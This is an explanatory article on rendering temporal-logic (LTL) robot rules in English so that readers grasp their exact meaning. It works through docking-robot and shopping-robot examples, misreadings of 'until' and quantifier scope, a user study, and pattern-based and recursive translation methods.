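# Putting temporal-logic rules into English that readers understand correctly

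## Temporal-logic rules and what it means to read one correctly

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must happen over time. An LTL formula can express that a door is always locked, or that every request eventually gets an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, Hans Kamp introduced the operator "until" in his 1968 doctoral dissertation, and Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977. Computer scientists first used LTL to check whether programs behave as intended. Roboticists later began using it to instruct robots. A person supplies a formula, and planning software looks for a course of action that makes it true.

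A robot that works from such formulas can answer somebody who asks why it acted as it did by citing the formula it followed, translated into English. The listener will usually not know logic, so the English sentence has to convey the rule's whole meaning.

Suppose a household robot follows the rule d U f, where d means "the robot is docked", f means "the battery is full", and U stands for "until". The robot states this rule in English as "stay docked until the battery is full". Under the formula, the robot may remain docked after the battery is full, but it breaks the rule if a broken charger leaves it waiting on the dock forever. A fluent English speaker can misread the sentence on either point, thinking that the robot must leave once the battery is full or that it keeps the rule by waiting forever.

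### States, traces and four operators

LTL treats time as a sequence of separate moments, each with exactly one successor. A state lists the basic statements that are true at one moment. The docking robot has four possible states: {d} (docked, battery not full), {d, f} (docked, battery full), {f} (away from the dock, battery full) and { } (away from the dock, battery not full). A trace is an infinite sequence of states that represents one complete history of the robot.

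Nobody can write out an infinite sequence, so it helps to have a convention. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people understand LTL, wrote four states followed by a fifth that repeats forever. Here is a trace in that style, with dots to mark the repetition:

{d} {d} {f} {f} { } …

The robot charges for two moments and is away from its dock from then on. Its battery is full for the first two moments away and not full after that. Positions count from 0, so the battery is first full at position 2.

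A basic statement such as d is true at a position if the state there lists it. The words "and", "or", "not" and "if" work as they do in ordinary logic, one position at a time. The four temporal operators look along the trace:

- G x ("always x") is true at a position if x is true there and at every later position. On the trace above, G d is false at position 0, because the robot is off its dock at position 2.
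- F x ("eventually x") is true at a position if x is true there or at some later position. F f is true at position 0, thanks to position 2. The present counts too: F f is true at position 3, where the battery is full for the last time.
- X x ("next x") is true at a position if x is true at the position immediately after it. X d is true at position 0 and false at position 1.
- x U y ("x until y") is true at position i if there is some position j, at or after i, where y is true, and x is true at every position from i up to but not including j. For d U f at position 0, choose j = 2. The battery is full there, and the robot is docked at positions 0 and 1, so the formula is true.

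A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The example trace satisfies d U f even though the formula is false at position 4, where the battery is not full and never will be again. After the battery is full for the first time, d U f no longer constrains the robot. A rule that applies at every moment needs G in front of it. G (d U f) is much stricter, and the example trace violates it.

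Operators can also nest. F G (not d) is true of a trace if the robot is never docked from some position onwards, as happens here from position 2. G (if d then F f) is true if, every time the robot is docked, the battery is full at that moment or later. The example trace also satisfies this formula, because the robot is docked only at positions 0 and 1 and the battery is full at position 2.

The formula x U y requires y to happen. The Stanford entry translates "I will keep trying until I succeed" as try U succeed, which in LTL is true only if success does come, however long it takes. The formula requires x to hold only at the moments before y. From position j onwards x may be true or false, so the robot may stay on the dock or leave. A robot whose battery is already full at position 0 therefore satisfies d U f without docking at all, because there are no earlier moments when d must be true.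 People who hear the words "stay docked" may find that odd.

Even logicians define "until" in more than one way. In the version common in philosophy, y must come strictly later than the present moment, and x must hold only at the moments strictly in between, so what holds at the present moment doesn't matter. A trace beginning { } {d} {f} satisfies d U f on that definition but violates it on the one given above, which computer scientists normally use. Readers need the formal definition to decide such cases, because the English word alone doesn't settle them.

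*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, examines in detail a variant called LTLf, which keeps the same formulas but interprets them over traces that end. On such a trace, G applies only through the last state, anything F or U requires to happen eventually must happen by then, and X x is false at the last state because that state has no successor.

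### Learned rules and justifications

A person can write a robot's rule by hand, or a program can infer one from observed behaviour. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) had a program search for LTL formulas that explain a demonstrator's behaviour. They looked for formulas that the demonstrations satisfy and random behaviour does not, because a formula that is true of everything would also fit the demonstrations. Among those, they preferred simple ones. They scored a trace by the fewest moments one would have to delete before it satisfied the formula, with later moments counting for less, so that they could tell a near miss from a wholesale violation. Earlier methods had inferred a reward function, a numerical score for the robot to maximise, and critics had objected that human instructors find such functions hard to understand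 and correct.

Researchers now usually pose the problem with two sets of examples. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) starts from a version in which one set shows desired behaviour, the other shows behaviour to avoid, and the task is to find the smallest formula that separates them with at most a given share of errors. The paper extends this version to allow for faulty recordings, such as those made when a sensor failed. The neighbouring field of extracting LTL specifications from hardware and software is large, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) identified 110 relevant papers.

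A learned rule is a formula that a program infers in this way and an agent then follows. Several formulas can fit the same examples. Suppose all the desired examples show the robot charging and then leaving as soon as its battery is full, and all the undesired ones show it leaving half-charged and coming back later to finish. The formula d U f fits every example. So does the weak until, d W f, which differs only in that it also allows the robot to stay docked forever if the battery never fills. A formula that requires the robot to leave the dock once the battery is full fits too. This matters for translation because the robot will follow whichever formula the program infers, even in situations that no demonstrator showed. The owner also can't check what was meant against an original English sentence, because the English is translated from the formula.

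Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) argue in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* that people will trust agents that work alongside them only if the agents follow human norms, and that the agents must also be able to explain those norms and how they guided a decision. They borrow Pat Langley's idea of "justified agency", in which a system follows society's norms and explains its actions in terms of them. From here on, a justification is an agent's answer to "why did you do that?" that cites one or more of its rules. A rendering of a formula is the English sentence that a program produces from it.

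Suppose the docking robot's owner calls it to clean up a spill, and it does not come. When asked why, it replies that it must stay docked until the battery is full. The reply is truthful, since the robot's rule is d U f and that rule kept it on the dock. The owner may still misunderstand the rule, and so be wrong about what the robot will do tomorrow. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) attributes the appeal of learning such formulas to LTLf being a "natural and explainable formalism". How well that description holds for an owner who hears only the English depends on the translation.

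### Correct readings and misreadings

A formula divides all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, write L(φ) for the set of traces that satisfy a formula φ. Two formulas are equivalent if their sets are equal, even if they are written differently, and one formula implies another if its set is a subset of the other's.

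We can compare a formula with a person's reading in the same way as with a second formula. Let R be the set of traces that the reader would judge to comply with the rendering. The reader has read the rule correctly if and only if R = L(φ). A reading is too weak if R contains a trace that violates the formula, because the reader would allow something the rule forbids. It is too strong if R leaves out a trace that satisfies the formula, because the reader would object to something the rule permits. A reading can be both too weak and too strong, on different traces.

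In the docking robot example, one owner believes the robot may wait on the dock forever if the battery never fills. Another believes the robot has to leave the dock once the battery is full (the exclusive reading of "until"). A third believes both.

| What the robot does | Trace | Formula d U f | Owner who allows endless waiting | Owner who expects it to leave | Owner who believes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
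| Charges, then leaves | {d} {d} {f} {f} { } … | satisfied | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Waits on a dead charger | {d} {d} {d} {d} {d} … | violated | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Charges, then stays put | {d} {d} {d, f} {d, f} {d, f} … | satisfied | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Wanders off half-charged | {d} { } {d} {f} { } … | violated | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The owner who allows endless waiting reads the formula too weakly, accepting every trace that satisfies it and some that don't. That owner might expect the robot to sit on a dead charger, whereas a robot trying to satisfy d U f has reason to get the charger repaired. The owner who expects the robot to leave reads the formula too strongly, and would conclude that a robot idle on the dock with a full battery had broken its rule. If an owner holds both beliefs, the set of traces they accept overlaps the set that satisfies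 the formula, but neither set contains the other. All three owners judge the first and last rows correctly, and those are the cases most people would think of first.

A distinguishing trace for two formulas satisfies one and violates the other. The trace with the dead charger distinguishes d U f from d W f. If no distinguishing trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent.

Roy and Huang base a method of learning rules on this idea. Their program keeps a set of candidate formulas, picks two that differ on some trace, and asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. In their leading example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them, and the intended rule is that every pickup leads to a delivery with no other pickup in between. At one point the program's best guess is that each pickup needs only a delivery somewhere after it. The trace {pickup} {pickup} {deliver} satisfies this guess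 but violates the intended rule, so the teacher rejects the trace and the program discards the guess. Across 36 target rules, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas, the program needed an average of 6.2 further questions after an initial sample of ten traces.

The teacher in these experiments was a simulation that always answered according to the target, so the figure shows how much a few well-chosen traces can reveal, but not how real people would answer. The experiments do suggest a way to find out what a reader believes, which is to put the reader in the teacher's role. If the reader and the formula disagree on even one trace, the reader has misread the formula, unless the answer was a slip. Agreement on any finite number of traces can't prove that the reading is correct, because infinitely many traces remain on which the two could disagree. A test can only rule out the particular misreadings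 that somebody has thought to list.

Whether a reading counts as correct also depends on which traces are compared. Roy and Huang sometimes used only traces that were possible in a given environment, and the average then fell to 2.5 further questions. In a house where chargers never fail, the trace with the dead charger cannot occur, so an owner who would wrongly excuse that trace will never be found to have misread the rule. The definition of correct reading above compares the two sets over all traces, including impossible ones. That standard is demanding, but an owner is especially likely to ask the robot for its reasons when a charger does fail.

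### Why repeating the sentence proves little

Asking people to repeat a temporal rule is a poor way to check whether they have understood it. The owner who allows endless waiting, the owner who expects the robot to leave, and the owner who has understood the rule can all repeat "stay docked until the battery is full" word for word, even though they disagree about which traces comply. A paraphrase is little better if it keeps the word "until", because they understand that word differently.

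Greenman and colleagues ran into this problem while designing their study, when they were asking people to put formulas into English. They realised that someone given Red U Green, a formula about two coloured lights, might write "Red is on until Green is on", which is correct but shows almost nothing about what the person thinks the formula means. So in later rounds they added questions that showed a formula together with a trace and asked whether the trace satisfied it. One reading they say they might otherwise have missed is the exclusive one, here the belief that the red light must go off when the green one comes on.

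A person can also write a correct formula while holding a wrong belief. For example, "(x until y) and F y" is equivalent to "x until y", because "until" already guarantees that y happens. Greenman and colleagues point out that the unnecessary addition suggests the writer thinks it doesn't. A person may also give a wrong answer because they were tired or ticked the wrong box. Greenman and colleagues therefore distinguish a mistake, which is any error, from a misconception, which is a wrong idea about the subject. A reader's set is meant to capture settled beliefs, so a single careless answer does not change it.

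For the docking robot, then, describing a case to the owner reveals more about their understanding than asking them to repeat the rule. In one such case, the charger has failed, the battery will never be full, and the robot stays on its dock forever. An owner who says the robot is still following its rule has misread it, even if they can quote the sentence exactly.

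## A robot that justifies its decisions by stating its rules

The docking robot is a made-up example, but Kasenberg and colleagues built a working program of the same kind. It plans from temporal-logic rules, answers questions about what it did, and states its rules in English when a user asks for them. They demonstrated it on a simulated shopping trip.

A user sends a robot to buy glasses and a watch but gives it only enough money for one of them. The robot can also pick things up and leave the store without paying. One rule requires it to bring out everything the user wants, but a stronger rule forbids stealing. The robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves.

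Every action in this simulated world has exactly one outcome, which the robot knows in advance, so it can work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Its justifications depend on these comparisons.

### Two rules and their costs

Kasenberg and colleagues wrote the rules in an extension of LTL that they call violation enumeration language (VEL). A basic statement in VEL can mention an object, so holding(watch) means "the robot is holding the watch". It can also use a variable, as in holding(o), and the formula must then specify which objects o covers. It can open with "for every o" or "for some o", as in ordinary logic. VEL also allows the variable to be declared "costly", written ⟨o⟩.

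Both of the robot's rules have a costly variable:

- Rule 1: ⟨o⟩ G not (leave and holding(o) and not bought(o))
- Rule 2: ⟨o⟩ F (leave and holding(o))

Rule 1 bans shoplifting: the robot may never leave while holding an object it has not bought. Under rule 2, the robot should leave with objects in hand. Because the variable is "costly", the robot checks the formula once for each object, and the violation cost is the number of objects for which the formula fails. Under rule 1, stealing both the glasses and the watch has a violation cost of 2, and stealing only the watch has a violation cost of 1.

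A robot that can't satisfy all its rules needs a way to compare violations, so each rule has a numerical weight and a priority. Among rules of equal priority, the robot minimises the weighted sum of the violations, so several small violations can outweigh a large one. But no number of lower-priority violations can outweigh a higher-priority one. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, give the example that nobody at a party should kill a guest to avoid having to remember the guest's name, however many times they might otherwise forget it.

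In the shop, the ban on shoplifting has the higher priority. These are the costs of the robot's main options:

| What the robot does | Cost under rule 1 | Cost under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Buys the watch and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buys the watch, steals the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Steals both | 2 | 0 |

The robot first narrows the options to those with the lowest cost under rule 1, which are the first three rows, and then looks among them for the lowest cost under rule 2. Buying the glasses ties with buying the watch, and the robot happens to choose the glasses. If the two rules had equal priority and equal weight, buying the watch and stealing the glasses would have a total cost of 1, the same as buying the glasses alone, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the honest plan.

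### Four answers to "why?"

The user can ask the robot to list its rules, its actions, or the rules it broke. The user can also ask a "why" question, which the program treats as asking why some formula is true of the robot's trace. The program first checks whether the formula is true. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the premise is false, and the robot replies that it bought the glasses. The program then checks whether the robot could have made the formula false. If the user asks why it didn't buy everything, the robot replies that buying everything was impossible.

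In the remaining cases, the robot could have acted otherwise, and the program has to choose an alternative to compare with what the robot did. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) describe how it does this in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*. The program negates the formula in the question, adds the result as a temporary rule that outranks all the others, and plans again. The new plan is the best the robot could have done, by its own rules, if it had been required to act differently.

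Sometimes the alternative is just as good. If the user asks why the robot bought the glasses, the best alternative is to buy the watch, so the robot answers that it "could have avoided buying the glasses" and that this "would not have broken more important rules". But if the user asks why it did not leave the store while holding everything, the robot answers that this "would have broken more important rules", because the only way to do it involves theft. If the user asks follow-up questions, the robot says that it would have picked up both objects, bought the watch and left. It identifies the violation as leaving with the glasses unpaid for and says that this is worse than not leaving with the watch. The robot has no answer for cases where the alternative is better, because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that it has already found the best plan its rules allow.

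### From formula to sentence

To give these answers, the program has to turn formulas into English clauses. Kasenberg and colleagues describe five steps. Here is what they do to the shoplifting rule:

1. The program replaces the costly variable with "for every". The rule becomes: for every o, G not (leave and holding(o) and not bought(o)).
2. It moves "not" to the front. Something that is false at every moment is never true, so "G not" becomes "not F". For the same reason, "for every o, not" becomes "not, for some o". The rule is now: not (for some o, F (leave and holding(o) and not bought(o))).
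3. It turns the conditions joined by "and" into a clause with a main verb: "I eventually leave the store while holding o, which I have not bought".
4. It removes "for some o" from the front and puts a determiner where the variable stood. The determiner for "some" is normally "a", but under a negation it is "any", which gives "holding any thing".
5. It drops "eventually" and negates the main verb: "I do not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought".

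When the robot lists its rules, the program adds "must", and the user reads "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought".

The third step needs the most care because conditions joined by "and" have no order in logic, but English clauses do. The program sorts the conditions so that positive ones come before negative ones and actions come before descriptions. The first condition supplies the main verb. Each later condition becomes a "which" clause if it is about an object already mentioned, and a "while" clause otherwise. The sorting is meant to produce "I leave the store while having bought" something instead of "I have bought" it "while leaving the store". It also reduces the chance of a double negative.

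The second step preserves the meaning, because the formulas before and after it are equivalent. The fifth step is riskier, but Kasenberg and colleagues defend it by arguing that English usually leaves "eventually" implicit, so "I did not buy the watch" generally means the speaker never bought it.

These steps work only for a small fragment of VEL. A formula must have exactly one temporal operator, G or F, applied to a list of conditions joined by "and". "Not" can appear in front of the whole list or individual conditions, as long as at least one condition is positive. Each condition can involve at most one variable object. The fragment excludes "or", "next", "until" and nested temporal operators, but it can express some simple conditionals. For example, the shoplifting rule amounts to "if you leave while holding something, you must have bought it".

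The docking robot's rule, d U f, therefore falls outside the fragment. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* that the planner accepts many more formulas than the language component. A robot of this design could follow "stay docked until the battery is full" without being able to state it. Kasenberg and colleagues thought they could add "or" fairly easily, but expected complex combinations of temporal operators to be much harder. They also doubted that every VEL formula has a coherent English equivalent.

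### One departure or several

Applied to rule 2, the same steps produce "I must leave the store while holding everything". After the first step, the formula is:

for every o, F (leave and holding(o))

For each object, there has to be some moment at which the robot leaves while holding it. Those moments can be different for different objects. The English sentence more naturally suggests a single departure with both objects in hand:

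F (leave and, for every o, holding(o))

Suppose that the robot has enough money for both objects but can carry only one at a time. It buys the glasses and takes them home, then comes back, buys the watch and takes that home too. If we leave out the purchases and the journeys, the trace is:

{leave, holding(glasses)} { } {leave, holding(watch)} { } …

This is a distinguishing trace, because it satisfies the robot's formula but violates the one that the English suggests. A reader who imagines a single departure reads the rule too strongly. They can't read it too weakly here, because a departure with everything is also a departure with each thing.

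The misreading could make a truthful robot look dishonest. After the two trips, the user asks why the robot didn't leave the store while holding everything. The question's premise is false under the robot's formula, so by the program's procedure the robot should reply "I left the store while holding everything". A user who watched it leave twice, with one object each time, would probably call that a lie.

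The two formulas agree whenever the robot can leave only once, as Kasenberg and colleagues assume in the 2020 paper, where a run ends as soon as the robot has left the store. They also agree if only one object is for sale, or if the robot never puts down anything it has picked up, because its last departure then includes everything it ever carried out. In the original scenario, the robot also can't pay for both objects, however many trips it makes. The published dialogues therefore never include a case in which the user's reading would matter.

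The shoplifting rule doesn't have this problem, because "for every object, at every moment" means the same as "at every moment, for every object". "For every" and G can therefore change places, and so can "for some" and F. The order matters when "for every" is combined with F, as in rule 2, or when "for some" is combined with G. For instance, a robot that must always be holding something might have to hold the same object throughout, or might be free to swap objects.

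English grammar doesn't settle which reading of rule 2 is right. The abstract of Ron Artstein's *Quantificational arguments in temporal adjunct clauses* (2005) discusses the sentence "few secretaries cried after each executive resigned". Although "each executive" is inside the "after" clause, the sentence can mean that for each executive, few secretaries cried after that person resigned. By analogy, "while holding everything" might also be read as taking the objects one by one, though "each" allows such readings more readily than "everything" does. Kasenberg and colleagues did not ask their participants how they understood "while holding everything".

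The same confusion can arise when people give the robot its rules. In the companion paper on dialogue, users add rules in English, with phrases such as "you must", and the program translates them into VEL. But the grammar that Arnold and colleagues give allows "for every" only at the front of a VEL formula. A user who says "you must leave the store while holding everything", meaning all in one trip, will get the rule that permits several trips. To require a single trip, the rule must list the objects by name: F (leave and holding(glasses) and holding(watch)).

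Even specialists can get the order wrong. The question "why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" asks why, for *some* object, the robot never left while holding it, and Arnold and colleagues translate it that way. The 2020 paper prints "for every" instead, which would mean that the robot left with nothing, when in fact it left with the glasses. The answer printed beside the formula fits "some", so this is presumably a misprint. Arnold and colleagues see it as an advantage of LTL that its concepts are close to those of natural language, which makes English renderings easier to generate. The individual words are close, but rule 2 shows that a program can find an English equivalent for each word and still lose the order in which they apply.

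### What "everything" leaves out

Replacing the costly variable with "for every" removes the count from the rule. In the table of costs above, the robot does better under rule 2 by leaving with one object than with none, but "I must leave the store while holding everything" doesn't convey that. On a strict reading, the robot breaks the rule equally in both cases. A user who reads it that way, and knows the robot can afford only one object, has no reason to expect it to buy anything.

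This mistake differs from the misreadings of "until" because the costly formula and the "for every" formula have exactly the same satisfying traces. A cost of zero means that the formula holds for every object. A user could therefore judge correctly whether each trace complies, and so meet the standard for a correct reading, but still misunderstand how the robot ranks the traces that don't comply. When the robot's rules conflict, that ranking determines what it does. In the 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues treat a rule of this type as shorthand for a separate rule about each object, all with the same weight and priority. The robot in effect has one rule about the glasses and another about the watch, but "everything" makes them sound like a single rule.

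Kasenberg and colleagues knew about the loss. They considered a phrase like "as little as possible" for costly variables but rejected it because it would make the sentences needlessly complex. In their papers, however, they describe rule 2 with words like "as many objects as possible", while the robot tells its users "everything".

The user can recover some of this by asking more questions. When asked which rules it broke, the robot mentions only that it did not leave while holding the watch, and an attentive user could work out from this that the glasses counted in its favour. When the robot lists its rules, it joins them with "and" and gives no sign that one outranks the other. The user learns of the ranking from the phrase "more important rules", but only after asking about an alternative that would have broken those rules.

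### What the evaluation measured

Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and lost one person's data to a technical fault. The remaining 89 each read five transcripts of conversations between a human and the shopping robot. There were three versions:

- In the full version, the robot spoke as described above.
- In the version without rules, its answers were vague and did not state any of its rules. The researchers wrote these answers by hand. When the human asked why it bought the glasses, for example, the robot said that it had no rule-related reason.
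- In the literal version, the robot gave the same information as in the full one but translated its formulas word for word, with results such as "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing".

After each transcript, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. The F value in the table compares the differences between the three groups with the variation within them. The last two columns give p values for comparisons of the full version with each of the other two.

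| Statement | F(2, 86) | Overall p | Against literal | Against no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate" | 14.26 | < .001 | < .001 | < .001 |
| "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | 16.82 | < .001 | < .001 | .001 |
| "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way" | 5.70 | .005 | .004 | .060 |

The full version got the highest ratings on both statements about understanding. Differences between the versions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings (partial eta squared was .25 and .28) and about an eighth of the variation in trust ratings (.12). The literal version and the version without rules did not differ significantly on any measure.

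The result for trust is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Kasenberg and colleagues predicted that people would trust their robot more than either alternative, and they wrote that the study confirmed this. But the comparison with the version without rules had a p value of .060, above the usual threshold of .05. Their 2020 paper more accurately reports an advantage over one of the two alternatives.

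All three measures are self-reports. A participant who agrees with "I understand how the robot makes decisions" could be mistaken. Nobody asked participants which behaviour the rules allow, such as whether two trips would satisfy rule 2, or whether a robot with money for one object would come home with nothing.

The comparison with the literal version shows why such questions would have been useful. "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing" is bad English, so it is unsurprising that people found it less intelligible. But it puts "for every thing" before "eventually", as the formula does. The fluent sentence, which people said they understood better, suggests a single departure. Perhaps participants got nothing from the literal version and the fluent one was better in every respect, but we can't determine that from ratings of agreement.

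Studies of related systems have since tested participants with questions that have right answers. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), participants read why a team of robots could not carry out a proposed plan, then judged whether another plan was feasible. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic answered questions about queries written in LTLf, the version of LTL for traces that end. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, though some did not understand constraints on the agent's trace and mostly ignored them. However, those formulas were queries about an agent's behaviour, not rules that the agent cited to justify itself.

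### Later ways of justifying a decision

In the companion paper on dialogue, the user can ask the robot to suppose that it didn't have to leave while holding everything, and then ask what it would have done. The robot answers that it would have left the store and broken no rules. This is a good way to find out how a rule affects the robot's behaviour. However, the user can only change the rules, and can't ask the robot to suppose that it had more money or could make a second trip.

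The 2020 paper adds a way to prove that a trace breaks a rule. Its example is a robot with no money in a shop with one object for sale. If the robot had picked up the object and left, three facts about the final moment would be enough to show that it had shoplifted: it has left the store, it is holding the object, and it has not bought it. The program searches for the smallest set of facts that proves the violation regardless of what else is true. It stores these facts, but the robot does not yet mention them in its replies.

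*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) develops a similar idea, finding the facts that guarantee a verdict, and adds a second kind of explanation, which gives minimal changes that would reverse the verdict. Its example is a delivery robot that must eventually answer every request with a delivery and must charge immediately after every low-battery reading. If the robot obeyed its rule, for instance, adding a low-battery reading just before a step at which it did not charge would turn the trace into a violation. The second kind of explanation might help somebody who has misunderstood the rule, because it shows a compliant trace beside an almost identical violating one.

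Facts about a trace are less useful to someone who misunderstands the robot's rule. Kasenberg and colleagues define their smallest set of facts for a listener who understands the formula completely but has not seen what the robot did. The docking robot's owner can watch the robot but is mistaken about its rule. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their robot keeps no record of what the listener knows or why they are asking, so it answers the question but cannot detect that the user expects a single trip.

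Another approach is to have people write the English. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a program that supervises a simulated taxi and uses a formal language for obligations instead of temporal logic. Whoever writes a rule can attach an English annotation to it, such as "Agent must be at a safe place because of emergency". For example, a passenger might ask to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, but the taxi heads west. The program then combines the annotations of the relevant rules to explain that a hurricane counts as an emergency, so the taxi must be somewhere safe and is heading to a shelter.

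No grammar limits what such annotations can express, and nothing guarantees that they match the rules. The formal wording can also mislead. One rule requires the taxi to be at the destination whenever it has a passenger, so the taxi breaks the rule as soon as somebody gets in. Another rule then requires it to head there. The explanation lists the obligation to be at the destination as unfulfilled, which a passenger might take as an admission of fault, although no taxi could have fulfilled it immediately. In temporal logic, the operator F would directly express the intended rule that the taxi must eventually reach the destination.

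Hand-written annotations also require somebody who already knows what each rule means. In the slides for their 2020 conference talk, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz said their long-term goal was agents that learn their objectives from language and behaviour and then explain their actions in terms of those objectives. When a program infers a rule on its own, there may be nobody to write the annotation, in which case the English has to come from the formula.

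## Translating any formula into English

The shopping robot's program can put only a small family of formulas into English, but a robot that learns its rules may learn a formula of any shape. In *Synthesis of LTL Formulas from Natural Language Texts*, a survey of translation between English and LTL, Brunello, Montanari and Reynolds (2019) regard translating free English into a formula as an open problem. They consider the reverse relatively easy, because a program can parse the formula and apply some heuristics to make the English sound natural.

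People who build such programs have been less consistent. Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*, agree that translating formulas into English is relatively easy, but they asked human experts to write the English whenever a formula was too complex or ambiguous for the program. Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026), in *VERIFY*, cite the same 2019 survey but call fluent, unambiguous rule-based translation an open challenge.

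The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Every LTL formula has exactly one parse, so a program can always produce some sentence. It is harder to produce a sentence from which a reader can recover the formula. To compare methods on this point, suppose that the docking robot has a new rule, in which "low" means "the battery is low":

G (if low then X (d U f))

Whenever the battery is low, the robot must be docked from the next moment until the battery is full. The X gives the robot one moment to reach the dock. A robot that is away from the dock when its battery runs low, and then docks, charges and leaves, produces the trace {low} {d} {f} { } …, which satisfies the rule.

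### Patterns and structured English

In the late 1990s, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected requirements for software and hardware and found the same few shapes again and again. They published a catalogue of these shapes, or patterns, which Brunello and colleagues put at 55 formulas. Each entry combines a pattern with a scope. In the "response" pattern, for example, one event must follow another. The scope can be the whole run, or only the stretch before or after some third event. Over the whole run, "s responds to p" is simply G (if p then F s). Before an event r, it is:

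if F r then ((if p then ((not r) U (s and not r))) U r)

Suppose p stands for a spill, s for the robot cleaning up and r for the owner coming home. Few people could read that formula, but a program that recognises the pattern can translate it as "before the owner comes home, the robot cleans up every spill". This sentence doesn't mention that if the owner never comes home, the opening condition F r is false and the robot may leave every spill where it is.

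Konrad and Cheng (2005) extended the catalogue to rules with time limits and added a structured English, a small grammar that produces sentences such as "Globally, it is always the case that if p holds, then s eventually holds". Similarly, in NASA's requirements tool FRET, an engineer fills in fields such as scope, condition, timing and response, and the tool generates the formula. Both systems were built for people who want to turn a requirement into a formula. A robot with a learned rule has to use them in reverse, to turn its formula into English, and can do so only if the grammar covers that formula.

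Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, needed a program that would accept any formula. Their LTL Tutor is a teaching website that generates formulas at random and describes them in English for students to translate back. The Tutor first compares a formula with a table of patterns, including these:

| Formula | English |
|---|---|
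| G (if a then F b) | Whenever a holds, eventually b will hold |
| G F a | There will always be a point in the future where a holds |
| F G (not a) | Eventually, it will never be the case that a holds |
| G (if a then X (b U c)) | Whenever a happens, b will hold until c holds |

The last row fits the docking robot's new rule and gives "Whenever the battery is low, the robot will be docked until the battery is full". This is good English, but it leaves out the X. An owner could reasonably conclude that the robot must already be docked when its battery is low, and would then reject the trace {low} {d} {f} { } …, which the rule allows. That reading is too strong, but it isn't also too weak. A battery is never low and full at once, so the version without X requires everything the original does and one more moment on the dock. Brunello and colleagues pair a very similar formula with a sentence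 that begins "After the button is pressed", and "after" conveys the delay better than "whenever".

Patterns cover much of what engineers write. Brunello and colleagues report a study of aerospace requirements in which the eight most common patterns accounted for over 80% of cases. But a learning program picks a formula because it is small and fits the examples, whether or not an engineer would have written it. Even a familiar rule can come out in an unfamiliar form. For example, not F (p and G (not s)) is equivalent to the response pattern, but a program that compares only the symbols will miss this. The program can instead test whether the learned formula is equivalent to each pattern in turn, and computers can always do this for LTL. Formulas that are equivalent to no pattern need another method.

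### Operator by operator

When no pattern matches, the Tutor falls back on recursive translation. The program has one English phrase for each operator. It writes the phrase for the outermost operator, then translates whatever that operator applies to in the same way, and stops when it reaches basic statements. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, print a complete set of such phrases. Applied to the docking robot's rule, they work like this:

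1. G becomes "always," followed by the translation of the rest.
2. "If low then" becomes "if the battery is low, then", followed by the translation of the rest.
3. X becomes "in the next state," followed by the translation of the rest.
4. d U f becomes "the robot is docked until the battery is full".

The result is "always, if the battery is low, then in the next state, the robot is docked until the battery is full". It keeps the X and covers every operator. What it loses is the brackets. In the formula, "until" joins only d and f. In the sentence, the words before "until" could be "the robot is docked", or that phrase together with "in the next state", or the whole conditional, or everything from "always" onwards. Each grouping is a different formula, and three traces are enough to tell all four apart:

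| Formula | Docks, charges, leaves: {low} {d} {f} { } … | Leaves half-charged, comes back: {low} {d} { } {d} {f} { } … | Battery never low and never full: { } { } … |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (if low then X (d U f)) | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| G (if low then ((X d) U f)) | violated | violated | satisfied |
| G ((if low then X d) U f) | violated | violated | violated |
| (G (if low then X d)) U f | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

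The first row is the robot's real rule. Under the second, the robot must still be docked at the moment when the battery becomes full, a small difference that nobody would guess from the English. An owner would probably dismiss the last two rows because they know enough about robots to find those rules odd, but that knowledge won't help with a rule about something unfamiliar.

Quansah and Bonnah state that a program can always recover the formula from their phrases. This isn't true of the phrases as printed, because the formulas in the first two rows yield the same words. The software presumably keeps brackets, because a sample string in *VERIFY*, which uses the same intermediate language, reads "Always(IF system_ready THEN (check_a Until check_b))". A person can follow those brackets on a screen, but a robot that answers aloud can't pronounce them.

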